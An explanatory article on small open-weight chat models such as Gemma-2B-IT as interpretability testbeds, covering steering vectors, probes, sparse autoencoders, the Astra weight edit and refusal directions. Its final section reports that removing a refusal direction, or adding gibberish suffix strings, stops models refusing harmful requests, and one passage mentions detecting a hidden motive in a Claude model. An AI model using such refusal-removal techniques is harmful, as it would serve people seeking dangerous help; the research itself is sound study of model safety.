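# Small open-weight chat models such as Gemma-2B-IT as testbeds for interpretability, and how far their results carry over to larger models

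## Small chat models and how their activations are read and changed

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts which piece of text is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on very large ones, with far too many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to inspect one by one. Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside these networks, and much of it uses models that are tiny by current standards. A typical choice is Gemma-2B-IT, a chat model of about two billion parameters that Google released in 2024. It is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its parameters, run it, and read or change any number it computes while producing an answer. Outsiders cannot do this with most frontier models, the most capable of their time, because their developers mostly keep the parameters private.

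A result from a two-billion-parameter model may hold for a model five hundred times larger, or it may be specific to small models. Researchers have tested this in several lines of experiment, nearly all of which use the same few operations on a model's activations.

### From text to activations

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that has 2,048 entries in Gemma-2B-IT. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, 18 in this model, which change the numbers.

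Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then works on each token separately. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) sets out the order of steps in a Gemma 3 layer, and the important steps are the two additions. Leaving out the rescaling before and after each part, they are:

h_mid = h + attention(h)

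h_next = h_mid + feedforward(h_mid)

Each layer adds to the vector it receives. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and token is an activation, written h. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, outputs a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

Layers work by adding to the residual stream, so an experimenter can add to it too. This is usually done with a hook, a small function that the software runs whenever the computation reaches a chosen layer. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) used hooks to read and change the residual streams of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 models. Experimenters need to check that hooks work as intended. In *Hidden Commitment* (2026), a study of cases where a model settles on one side without stating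 it, some early hooks changed a Gemma model's text when they were supposed to do nothing, and the study excluded those runs from its causal claims.

### Base models, chat models and templates

Chat models are trained in two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict text by training on trillions of tokens, which produces a base model. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. The second stage, instruction tuning, turns the base model into a chat model; the "IT" in Gemma-2B-IT stands for "instruction-tuned". According to *Gemma* (2024), Google DeepMind's report on the first generation, this stage began with training on example prompts and responses. Google then used reinforcement learning, with rewards from a second model trained on human preferences between answers.

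A chat model is tuned on input in a fixed layout, the chat template. Special tokens mark where each turn starts and ends and whether it belongs to the user or the model. Without these tokens a Gemma model can still write coherent text, but according to *Gemma*, such input is unlike the tuning data and will very likely lead to worse output. The template also matters for experiments on activations, because someone who collects activations from bare text and then steers a templated conversation is working with two different kinds of input. Templates also change between model generations. Gemma 4, for example, has new turn markers and a switch for a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer.

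Formatting affects small models somewhat more than large ones. *Gemma 2* (2024) reports scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, under 12 combinations of formatting and evaluation. The standard deviation of the scores was 2.1 points for the 2B model, 0.9 for the 9B and 1.0 for the 27B.

### The Gemma generations and where they sit on the scale

"Gemma 2B" can refer to two different networks. The first-generation model has 18 layers. The Gemma 2 version has 26 layers and somewhat longer activation vectors, and Google trained it by distillation, which means it learned to match a larger model's next-token probabilities instead of learning only from the token that actually came next.

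Gemma 3 was released with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, but not 2 billion (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). Google later added a 270-million-parameter model, with 170 million parameters in the embedding table and 100 million in the transformer layers (*Introducing Gemma 3 270M*).

The 2026 generation of Gemma again includes a model with about two billion parameters, if only "effective" parameters are counted. Gemma 4 E2B has 2.3 billion of these and 5.1 billion parameters in total. Google DeepMind attributes the difference to per-layer embeddings. Each layer has its own small lookup table with an entry for every token, and these tables take up space but need very little computation. Because they also add information about the token at every layer, the residual stream is not quite the single channel it was in earlier Gemma models. The larger E4B has 4.5 billion effective parameters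 out of 8 billion.

Parameter count is a poor guide to ability across these generations, so a finding from "a two-billion-parameter model" needs a date. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* lists a score of 15.6% for the Gemma 2 2B chat model. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists 60.0% for Gemma 4 E2B with thinking switched on.

Most of the models that researchers compare with Gemma come from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) compares Gemma 2 2B with Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) includes Llama 3.2 3B, whose activations are 3,072 numbers long. For larger sizes, *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) lists the dimensions of 18 models with up to 120 billion parameters. In the table, "width" is the length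 of one activation in the residual stream. The width for E4B comes from Google's configuration file. The width for E2B is calculated from the embedding table, which has 400 million parameters for 262,000 tokens, or about 1,500 per token.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Width | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 2B | 2.5 billion | 18 | 2,048 | *Gemma* |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.6 billion | 26 | 2,304 | *Gemma 2* |
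| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 26 | 1,152 | *Opaque Serial Depth* |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 34 | 2,560 | *Opaque Serial Depth* |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2.3 billion effective | 35 | about 1,500 | *Gemma 4 Technical Report* |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4.5 billion effective | 42 | 2,560 | Google |
| Qwen 3 4B | 4 billion | 36 | 2,560 | *In-Context Learning* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 32 | 4,096 | *In-Context Learning* |
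| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2 billion | 42 | 3,584 | *Gemma 2* |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.2 billion | 46 | 4,608 | *Gemma 2* |
| Llama 70B | 70.6 billion | 80 | 8,192 | *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification* |
| Qwen 72B | 72.7 billion | 80 | 8,192 | *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification* |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 120 billion | 36 | 2,880 | *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification* |

The last row looks odd because GPT-OSS, an open-weight family from OpenAI, uses a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer holds many alternative feed-forward networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so the total number of parameters can grow without longer activations or more layers. The biggest open-weight models all work this way. A June 2026 leaderboard in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* includes Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which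 has 1.6 trillion and uses 49 billion. The leaderboard lists no parameter count for its top model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which is closed.

### Finding a direction, steering and probing

Much work on activations starts from the idea that a model represents a concept or a tendency as a direction, a particular way for the activation to lean. The simplest recipe for finding one is the difference in means:

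v = mean(h | property) − mean(h | no property)

Suppose the property is politeness. The experimenter runs polite and impolite replies through the model, records the activations at one layer, averages each group and subtracts one average from the other. This removes what the groups have in common but keeps any other differences between them, so if the polite replies are also longer, v is partly a direction for length. The dataset can be small; *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), which compares steering methods, used 72 contrasting pairs of responses for each concept.

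Steering adds such a vector to the activations while the model is writing:

h' = h + αv

The multiplier α is the steering strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. A value of α is hard to interpret on its own because activations differ greatly in size from layer to layer. In the 46-layer Gemma model of *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), the average length of the residual-stream vector rises from roughly 940 at the first layer to 19,400 at layer 31 and 42,900 at the last. A steering vector of length 1,000 would be slightly longer than the average activation at the first layer, but only about 2% as long as the average at the last. Steering strengths from different layers or models are comparable only when researchers report them as a fraction of the usual activation length.

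A linear probe leaves the activation alone and computes a score from it:

score = w·h + b

Here w·h is the sum of each number in h multiplied by its matching weight in w, and b shifts the sum so that zero is the dividing line. Training adjusts w and b so that labelled examples with the property score above zero and the others score below.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It learns the dictionary from unlabelled activations, so unlike the previous two methods, it doesn't require someone to name the property first. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) gives the encoding of an activation h as f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc) and the reconstruction as ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec, where σ sets most entries of f to zero and the columns of W_dec are the dictionary. For Gemma 3 4B, which has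 2,560 numbers per activation, the paper's dictionaries range from about 16,000 directions to a million.

### A worked example in three dimensions

In a toy example, a model's activations have three numbers each, and four replies have known labels. The probe has w = (1, 0, 0) and b = −2, so it uses only the first number and subtracts two from it.

| Activation | Polite? | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
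| (3, 1, 2) | yes | 1 |
| (5, 1, 0) | yes | 3 |
| (1, 2, 1) | no | −1 |
| (1, 0, 3) | no | −1 |

The polite activations average (4, 1, 1) and the impolite ones (1, 1, 2). Subtracting gives v = (3, 0, −1).

A fifth activation, h = (1, 3, 2), has a probe score of 1 − 2 = −1, which is on the impolite side. Steering with α = 1 gives h' = (1, 3, 2) + (3, 0, −1) = (4, 3, 1), which raises the score to 4 − 2 = 2. With α = 0.5, the steered activation would be (2.5, 3, 1.5) and its score would be 0.5, just on the polite side.

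Adding αv changes any linear probe's score by exactly α(w·v), here 3α, whatever the model goes on to write. The jump from −1 to 2 therefore doesn't show that steering made the reply more polite. To check that, someone has to read the finished reply.

### Reading a property and changing behaviour

If a probe scores well on new examples, the activations contain information about the property, but the rest of the model may never use it. Suppose the later layers of the toy model use only the third number. The probe uses only the first, so it still sorts every reply correctly, but pushing the activation along the probe's direction, (1, 0, 0), doesn't change the output. Pushing along v does, because the third number in v is −1.

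Steering directly tests whether changing a model's activations affects its behaviour, but almost any large enough change will alter what the model writes. The standard control is to add random directions of the same length and compare their effects with that of the chosen direction. In *Hidden Commitment*, steering a Gemma model toward a different choice of source flipped the choice in 28 of 960 cases, against 2 of 960 for random directions, which is a real but weak effect. The text changed in 83 cases with the chosen direction and in 39 with random ones, so a good part of the change was not specific to the chosen direction. Whether the model reveals its hidden choice could also be read from the Gemma activations, but the study found no robust way to change this by intervening on them. It reports a steering result for this property in a Qwen model.

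### Scoring detectors and matching layers

Accuracy is misleading when one class is rare. *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (2026) trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether its answer would be correct. One of the models, SmolLM2-1.7B, answered only 9 of 193 new prompts correctly. A detector that always predicted "wrong" would be 95% accurate on those prompts but would never identify a correct answer.

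Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the accuracy on positive examples with the accuracy on negative ones. The always-"wrong" detector gets 0% on the positives and 100% on the negatives, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as guessing. AUROC needs no dividing line. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The SmolLM2 probes had AUROCs between 0.505 and 0.519, and the best probe on Gemma 4 E2B reached 0.557. Another of the paper's measures still met its pass mark on SmolLM2, but only because correct answers were so rare.

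AUROC can stay high while balanced accuracy falls. If b in the toy probe were −4 instead of −2, the four scores would be −1, 1, −3 and −3. Both polite replies would still score higher than both impolite ones, so AUROC would stay at 1, but one polite reply would now fall below zero and balanced accuracy would drop to 0.75. This comes up when researchers try a probe in a new setting, where it may still rank examples correctly even though the old threshold no longer separates them.

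Comparisons between models also need a way to match layers. Relative depth, a layer's position divided by the number of layers, is a better first guess than the raw layer number, though two models won't necessarily perform the same computation at the same relative depth. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* intervened at layer 20 in two Gemma 2 chat models, which is about 77% of the way through the 2B model but 48% through the 9B. By relative depth, the matching layer in the 9B would be about 32. McDougall and colleagues used relative depth to choose layers when they trained dictionaries spanning several layers. They chose points at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85%, which are layers 7, 13, 17 and 22 in Gemma 3 1B and layers 16, 31, 40 and 53 in the 27B.

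### What "carries over" can mean

When people say that a result from a small model "carries over" or "transfers" to a larger one, they may mean any of three things. The first is that the finding itself appears again at another size, as when a pattern in how one model represents emotions also appears in a different model.

A method carries over when the same procedure works on a model of another size. The experimenter collects new activations from the larger model, computes a new vector from them and finds that it steers that model. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* is designed to test this by using the same kind of training data and the same methods at 2B and 9B. Success would show that the procedure finds something usable in each model, but not that the two models represent a concept alike.

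The strongest claim about transfer is that a steering vector computed in the small model also works in the large one. The vector can't be added directly to the larger model's activations, because a vector from Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers and an activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584. Researchers must first convert the vector, usually by running the same texts through both models and fitting a map from one set of activations to the other, and then show that the converted vector still steers the larger model.

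## Why researchers experiment on two-billion-parameter models, and what limits them

Closed models don't expose their activations, so most people who study activations have to use open-weight models. A company's own researchers can work on its closed models, but nobody else can rerun their experiments. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) noted that much of the sparse autoencoder research on modern models had used proprietary ones, which made it harder for other researchers to build on.

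### Memory and cheap repetition

Open weights still have to fit in memory. At the usual 16-bit precision each parameter takes two bytes, so the sums are short:

Gemma 2 2B: 2.6 billion × 2 bytes = 5.2 GB

A trillion-parameter model: 1,000 billion × 2 bytes = 2,000 GB

A good gaming computer can hold a two-billion-parameter model. A trillion-parameter model needs a rack of specialised hardware, since it takes up 500 GB even with every parameter rounded to four bits. A mixture-of-experts design doesn't help much, because each token may need different feed-forward networks from the one before, so all of them have to be quickly accessible.

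Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, studied twelve models, the base and chat versions of six networks with between 2 and 9 billion parameters, on a single graphics card with 48 GB of memory. A 70-billion-parameter model would need about 140 GB just to load its weights. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, ran every experiment on GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter base model from 2019, in about twenty minutes without a graphics card.

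Speed matters as much as memory because steering experiments have so many settings. Trying every combination of 26 layers, eight strengths and five random seeds takes 1,040 runs per prompt. A researcher who has time for only a handful of runs has to guess the layer and strength, so a failure may mean only that the guess was bad.

Because small models take little compute to run, researchers can also run more controls. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, looked for sparse-autoencoder features that predict when Gemma 3 1B and 4B will answer a multiple-choice question wrongly. They took questions from eight datasets, wrote each in three formats, shuffled the answer order and asked for the answer in three ways, which came to about 1.47 million prompts. Some features predicted errors, and changing the ones that passed screening shifted the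 model's preferences more than changing randomly chosen active features. But the answer rarely flipped, and the same change could help under one format or answer order and hurt under another. If they had used only one format, they could easily have reported features as signs of error when those features partly reflected the question's layout.

### Gemma Scope

A sparse autoencoder takes a lot of compute to train, so many researchers use one that someone else has released. Google DeepMind's two Gemma Scope releases are the main reason so much of this work uses Gemma.

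The first release has more than 400 autoencoders in its main set and more than 2,000 counting all variants. Lieberum and colleagues estimate that the project took over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3. They also saved roughly 20 pebibytes (22 petabytes) of activations, because regenerating them for every training run would have cost more than keeping them. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, which they stored at four bytes each, so eight billion tokens at one layer fill about 115 terabytes.

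| | Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Base models, every layer | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
| Base models, some layers | Gemma 2 27B, three layers | none |
| Chat models | Gemma 2 9B, three layers | all five sizes |
| Data stored | about 22 petabytes | about 110 petabytes |

The first release did not include dictionaries for the 2B chat model, although many of the behaviours people want to study, such as how a model refuses requests or talks about itself as an assistant, come largely from instruction tuning. Researchers working on Gemma 2 2B IT had to use a dictionary trained on the base model's activations from ordinary text without chat markers, or else switch to the 9B chat model, which had dictionaries for only three layers.

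It is uncertain how much using a base model's dictionary to study its chat version distorts results. According to McDougall and colleagues, earlier DeepMind work had found that a dictionary moved from a base model to its chat version usually keeps most of its directions. So the base dictionary probably describes most of what happens in the chat model. But a study of refusal may need the few directions that instruction tuning adds or changes, and the dictionary could perform well on average without them. Difference-in-means vectors and probes avoid the problem, because the experimenter computes them from the chat model itself.

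Gemma Scope 2 includes dictionaries for the chat models. McDougall and colleagues took each base model's dictionary and trained it further on the chat model's own replies to prompts from two public collections of conversations. They argue that the 27B model matters for behaviours that appear only at larger sizes, but the smallest models have the fullest set of tools. Cross-layer transcoders, which trace a computation as it passes through many layers, grow with the square of the number of layers, and the release has them only for the 270M and 1B models. Gemma 3 has no 2B version, so researchers who want Gemma Scope 2 tools for a model near that size now use 1B or 4B, as Nourbakhsh and colleagues did.

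### Collecting activations from a trillion parameters

*Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes what the same kind of work requires on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire wanted activations from one layer over three billion tokens, enough to train a first sparse autoencoder. Collecting them at 100 tokens a second would have taken about a year.

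On a small model, an experimenter can attach a hook to a layer and save its activations. This doesn't work well on Kimi, because one copy of the model is split across eight graphics processors and only runs fast inside an inference server, software that rearranges the work to keep the processors busy. The server joins tokens from unrelated documents into one long batch and cuts long documents into pieces, so Goodfire modified it to record which document and position each activation came from. Goodfire copied the activations at a point in each layer where the processors had already merged their partial results, then moved them to disk in the background without pausing the model.

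The finished system processed 14,000 tokens a second on one eight-processor machine. That machine would need about 60 hours to process three billion tokens, and ten machines did it in six. The compressed activations took up 33 terabytes. Goodfire then trained an autoencoder on them and steered the model's reasoning as the model wrote.

Activation research is possible on large open models, but Goodfire needed eighty processors and custom engineering to get one layer, while Gemma Scope offers every layer of a 2B model as a free download. A university group with enough money can run a planned test on a trillion-parameter model, but it can't easily try forty ideas first to see which deserve a test.

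### A month of experiments on Qwen3.5-0.8B

Small models also make it easy to check other people's claims, and one result from November 2026 was checked unusually thoroughly. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without training it. Astra changed 0.016% of the parameters, and the score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

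The small model's trouble was that it kept repeating itself. In thinking mode it ran into the limit of 32,768 tokens on 93% of the problems, usually without ever giving an answer. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructs the repair from the published logs:

1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a version that went round in circles.
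2. It averaged the activations at one layer over each group and subtracted. The result, scaled to length 1, is a "loop direction" u, an ordinary difference in means.
3. The feed-forward network in each layer ends with a matrix whose columns are the vectors it can add to the residual stream. In two layers, Astra picked the 64 columns that pushed hardest toward looping, and changed each column w to w − 6(u·w)u.

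A column that used to add 1 unit of u now adds 1 − 6 = −5 units, so it pushes the model away from looping whenever the model uses it. The edit changes 64 columns of 1,024 numbers in each of two layers, or 131,072 parameters in total. On practice problems, the model scored about 9% unedited, 12.5% with an edit along a random direction, and 55% with this edit.

Takehi and colleagues presented the edit as a sign that language models can natively read and write the weights of other networks. A day later, Honnibal (2026) objected in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that Astra had not worked from raw weights in this experiment, since it wrote Python programs and could run Qwen on up to 50 batches of practice problems. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) then showed in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* that the edit is equivalent to steering, meaning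 that it pushes activations along a fixed direction by an amount that depends on the current activation. They also improved the edit by training the part that sets the size of the push. Barry replaced Astra's hours of trial and error with a standard optimisation method that took minutes and changed an eighth as many parameters. That version scored 51.7%, against 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same test.

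*A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) also reproduced Astra's edit, which scored 52.1%, and compared it with ordinary training, which the original work had not done. Training at most 139,750 parameters for two to nine minutes on one graphics card gave 45.6% to 45.7% at the same token limit. When the model was limited to only 4,096 tokens, training gave 39.5%, compared with 6.7% for Astra's edit. Some of these trained edits do the same thing as adding three fixed vectors to the residual stream. Combining Astra's edit with a half-strength trained edit gave 62.2%.

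All of this happened within 22 days, which would hardly be possible with a model that needs eight processors to load. But with thinking mode switched off, which is Qwen's default, the unedited model scores 44–52%, according to a re-run cited in Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026). Most of the sixfold gain therefore came from repairing a known fault in one model, which shows what can go wrong with a small testbed. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, Astra raised the score from 6.8% to no more than 7.7%. Takehi and colleagues accept that the edit could remove an obstacle but couldn't supply an ability the model lacked.

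Another weakness, which Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming*, is that Astra made only one attempt at each budget of test runs. With 25 runs of the small model, Astra's edit reached just 14.1% on MATH-500. The reproductions establish that the 50-run edit works, but not how often Astra would find an edit like it.

### What a small model can't show

Researchers can steer or probe a behaviour only if the model has it. In a section on limitations, Munigety warns against assuming that numbers from GPT-2 small carry over to larger models, and adds that some behaviours seen in frontier models, such as planning and awareness of being tested, "simply are not present in GPT-2 to be studied". GPT-2 small has about a twentieth of the parameters of Gemma 2 2B and no instruction tuning, so the warning applies less strongly to current chat models. Even so, when a method fails to find a behaviour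 in a 2B model, the method may not work, or the behaviour may be too weak at that size for any method to find.

Munigety lists other restrictions that are just as common in small-model work: a single task built from sentence templates, and an autoencoder with only 1,024 features. The main result could depend on any of these. Features that fired for one particular name influenced the model's choice of name, but the model was still right on 98% of prompts after Munigety removed fifteen of them at once. A bigger autoencoder might have found features that mattered more. Or language models may usually store such information in several places, as Munigety suspects, in which case the result would also hold for larger models.

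Experiments that rely on what a model reports about itself are particularly fragile, since some small models lean toward answering yes whatever the question.

Another problem is that model families can fail in different ways. Datta and colleagues asked models how many times a letter occurs in a word, with one, two and three as equally common correct answers. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing, but Gemma and Qwen models nearly always gave the same answer, typically one, while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly. Researchers who studied only Gemma might have explained why it favors "one" and missed what the families had in common.

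Datta and colleagues found that probes could read the correct count from activations in the early and middle layers, but a few components near the end of the network then suppressed the correct answer. The pattern appeared in both base and chat models and persisted from 2B to 9B in Gemma, so they conclude that lack of scale is not the main cause of the failure. That seems fair for the range they tested, but this is only a fourfold increase in size, and the largest open models are more than a hundred times bigger than the 9B.

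### Size, capability and depth

Parameter count is a poor guide to ability when models come from different years, as the MMLU-Pro scores of the Gemma generations showed. One capability index even ranks Qwen 3.5 2B above the older Llama 3.3 70B, according to researchers who tested lie-detection probes on models with two billion to a trillion parameters.

Comparing models from different generations makes it hard to tell whether size explains a result. If a steering vector works on a 2026 model with two billion parameters and fails on a 2024 model with 70 billion, size could be the reason, but so could the training data, the instruction tuning, the ability to reason at length or the architecture. It is fairer to compare sizes from one generation of one family, such as Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The Llama pair in Datta and colleagues is slightly less well matched, because the 3B model is from version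 3.2 and the 8B from version 3.1. Even in a well-matched pair, the larger model is usually more capable as well. To tell whether size or ability drives a result, researchers also need models that are similar in one and different in the other, and the uneven progress between generations helps them find such models.

Researchers also have to choose which layer to study. Relative depth gives them only a starting point, and they can miss a real effect if they choose the wrong layer. This risk also applies to steering benchmarks and to larger models. In one test on Claude Haiku 3.5, researchers used a method that turns activations into text. The text mentioned a hidden motive when the activations came from just before the model's midpoint, but never when they came from two-thirds of the way through.

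### Are newer tools better on large models?

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic developed that method, the natural language autoencoder, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Some interpretability researchers have the impression that it and another recent tool, the Jacobian lens, give cleaner results on large models such as Claude than on open models, even those with 27 or 70 billion parameters. If so, a researcher with a 2B model could not make up for the disadvantage by repeating experiments.

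A natural language autoencoder has two halves, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One half receives an activation and writes a description of it in a few short paragraphs. The other half reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction:

loss = mean(‖h − rebuilt h‖²)

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the rebuilt activation is no better than always guessing the average and 1 if it is perfect. The loss doesn't require the text to make sense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both halves on summaries written by Claude.

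The descriptions helped the team trace a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian. They suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied, which led the team to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. But the descriptions also contain many false statements about the input text, and the rate did not fall as training went on. They are more reliable about broad themes than about details, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more reliable than claims that don't.

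The paper's evidence on model size is mixed. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 did better than those for Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5, which are from Anthropic's smaller line, on four of five tests of whether its descriptions contained known information. But Opus had the lowest fraction of variance explained throughout. The three also had different training budgets, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their curves "independent demonstrations rather than a controlled comparison across model scale".

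One experiment suggests the opposite. Claude plans its rhymes ahead, and the team tried to change a planned "rabbit" to "mouse" by editing the description of the activation, rebuilding the activation from the edited text, and replacing the original with the result. This had no effect on Opus 4.6 but worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, where the autoencoder was trained at the layer in which earlier work had located the planning. The choice of layer may well explain the difference. Adding the edit as a steering vector changed the rhyme in Opus in roughly half of the attempts.

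The clearest figure for an open model comes from Gemma 3 27B, whose autoencoder went from explaining 38% of the variance to 71% after a day and a half of training on sixteen H100 processors. The autoencoders for Claude models reached 60% to 80%, so the open model is not behind by this measure. But the Opus results show that a high score doesn't guarantee good descriptions, so this comparison doesn't refute the impression that open models are behind.

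Nobody seems to have tried natural language autoencoders on a two-billion-parameter chat model. A comment in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a Hacker News thread about the release, lists versions for Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B. A trial at 2B would be hard to interpret, because the half of the autoencoder that describes activations is a copy of the model under study. Poor descriptions might mean that the model's activations are muddled, or just that a 2B model is bad at describing them. Training a large model to describe a small model's activations would help to separate these explanations.

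The Jacobian lens asks what a small nudge to an activation does to the model's output. It averages this effect over many texts:

J = mean(change in final activation ÷ change in activation at this layer)

Both activations are lists of numbers, so J is a matrix with an entry for each pair of numbers, one from each activation. Combining J with the table that turns final activations into token scores gives a vector for each token in the vocabulary. Moving that layer's activation in the vector's direction makes the model more likely to produce the token. Anthropic introduced the tool on its own closed models, and Elie applied it to open ones in *J-space, open models*.

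Elie describes everything in the study except a personal note as "vibe coded", and says that Fable, an AI model, suggested some of the experiments, ran them almost on its own and wrote the article. Elie also claims no expertise in the field. The data is public, so others can check the measurements, but the design and interpretation deserve more caution than usual.

Comparing the vectors at every pair of layers in Qwen 3 1.7B shows three blocks: a group of early layers, a long middle section and a short group at the end. Anthropic had described a similar middle section in Claude as a workspace, so at least this coarse structure is present in a model of under two billion parameters. Layers at the same relative depth in different models are related but not interchangeable. They score around 0.5 to 0.7 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical geometry, while two separate fits of the same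 model score about 0.997.

Small set-ups can mislead, as one of the study's own corrections shows. In texts of 128 tokens, a nudge to a middle layer of the Qwen model seemed to lose little of its influence over distance. The effect 96 tokens later was 0.56 times the effect 12 tokens later. In texts of 4,096 tokens the ratio fell to 0.26, which showed that the apparent persistence was mostly a product of the short window.

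These figures measure the shape of the vectors and how long their influence lasts, but not how readable the lens's output is, which is what the impression about large models concerns. A fair test would take several sizes of model from one family, train the lens the same amount on each and score the results on the same questions. Until someone runs that test, we can't tell whether better results on Claude come from the model's size, its training or the effort Anthropic has put into its own models.

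## Refusing harmful requests: models from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters

Refusal is a useful test case for small models because researchers have run the same experiment on it at many sizes. During instruction tuning, chat models learn to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a burglary. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction behind this behaviour in all 13 open-weight chat models they tested.

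Four of these are Qwen models, with 1.8, 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. The others are Gemma 2B and 7B, Yi 6B and 34B (from the Chinese company 01.AI), Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B, and Llama 3 8B and 70B. The Gemma 2B is the original 18-layer Gemma-2B-IT. Google and Meta trained their models to refuse using preferences between answers, while the Qwen and Yi models learned to refuse from example answers, so the result doesn't depend on one method of safety training.

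### One direction in each of thirteen models

Arditi and colleagues computed the difference between a model's mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They did this at every layer for each template token between the request and the reply, which gave one candidate vector per layer and token. Llama 3 has five of these tokens, so there were 160 candidates for the 32-layer 8B model and 400 for the 80-layer 70B model. They tested the candidates on separate requests and kept one per model.

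In a test on 100 harmless requests, adding each model's vector to its activations made it start refusing. When asked about the physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B normally lists benefits starting with flexibility and strength. With the vector added, it refused on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Suppressing the vector's direction made the models far less likely to refuse harmful requests.

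Both the finding and the method carried over to the larger models, with a separate vector for each model. A researcher who had tested only Gemma-2B-IT and drawn conclusions from it would have been right about Llama 3 70B, at least on the main question.

Some strings of near-gibberish stop a model from refusing when a user adds them to a request. Arditi and colleagues examined how such a string affects the refusal direction, but only in Qwen 1.8B, their smallest model, and with a single string.

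### What differed between sizes

The table shows the relative depth of the layer each model's chosen direction came from. The last column measures how strongly adding that direction induced refusal of harmless requests. It gives the log-odds that the reply starts with a token typical of that model family's refusals. A score of 0 means a 50% chance, 2 about 88% and 7 about 99.9%. Without the added direction, all of these requests scored below 0.

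| Model | Layers | Relative depth | Refusal score with the direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | 24 | 0.63 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 7B | 32 | 0.53 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 40 | 0.58 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 72B | 80 | 0.78 | 1.9 |
| Yi 6B | 32 | 0.63 | 2.0 |
| Yi 34B | 60 | 0.62 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 2B | 18 | 0.56 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 28 | 0.50 | 6.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 0.44 | 5.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 0.65 | 2.8 |
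| Llama 2 70B | 80 | 0.26 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 0.38 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 0.31 | 0.1 |

Relative depth has no steady trend with size. The shallowest and deepest directions both come from large models, Llama 2 70B and Qwen 72B. The selection rule excluded the last fifth of the layers, because a vector from there might do little more than make the model start its reply with "I", as in "I cannot". The Qwen 72B direction came from just before this cutoff. Because of the exclusion, the table can't show that refusal directions avoid the final layers.

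The refusal scores hardly change with size in Qwen, Yi and Gemma. In Llama 3 they fall from 7.7 to 0.1, which is close to even odds of refusing. This drop doesn't show that the 70B model resists steering, because Arditi and colleagues ranked the candidate directions by a different test and required only that this score be above zero. Another candidate might have induced refusal in the 70B model much more strongly.

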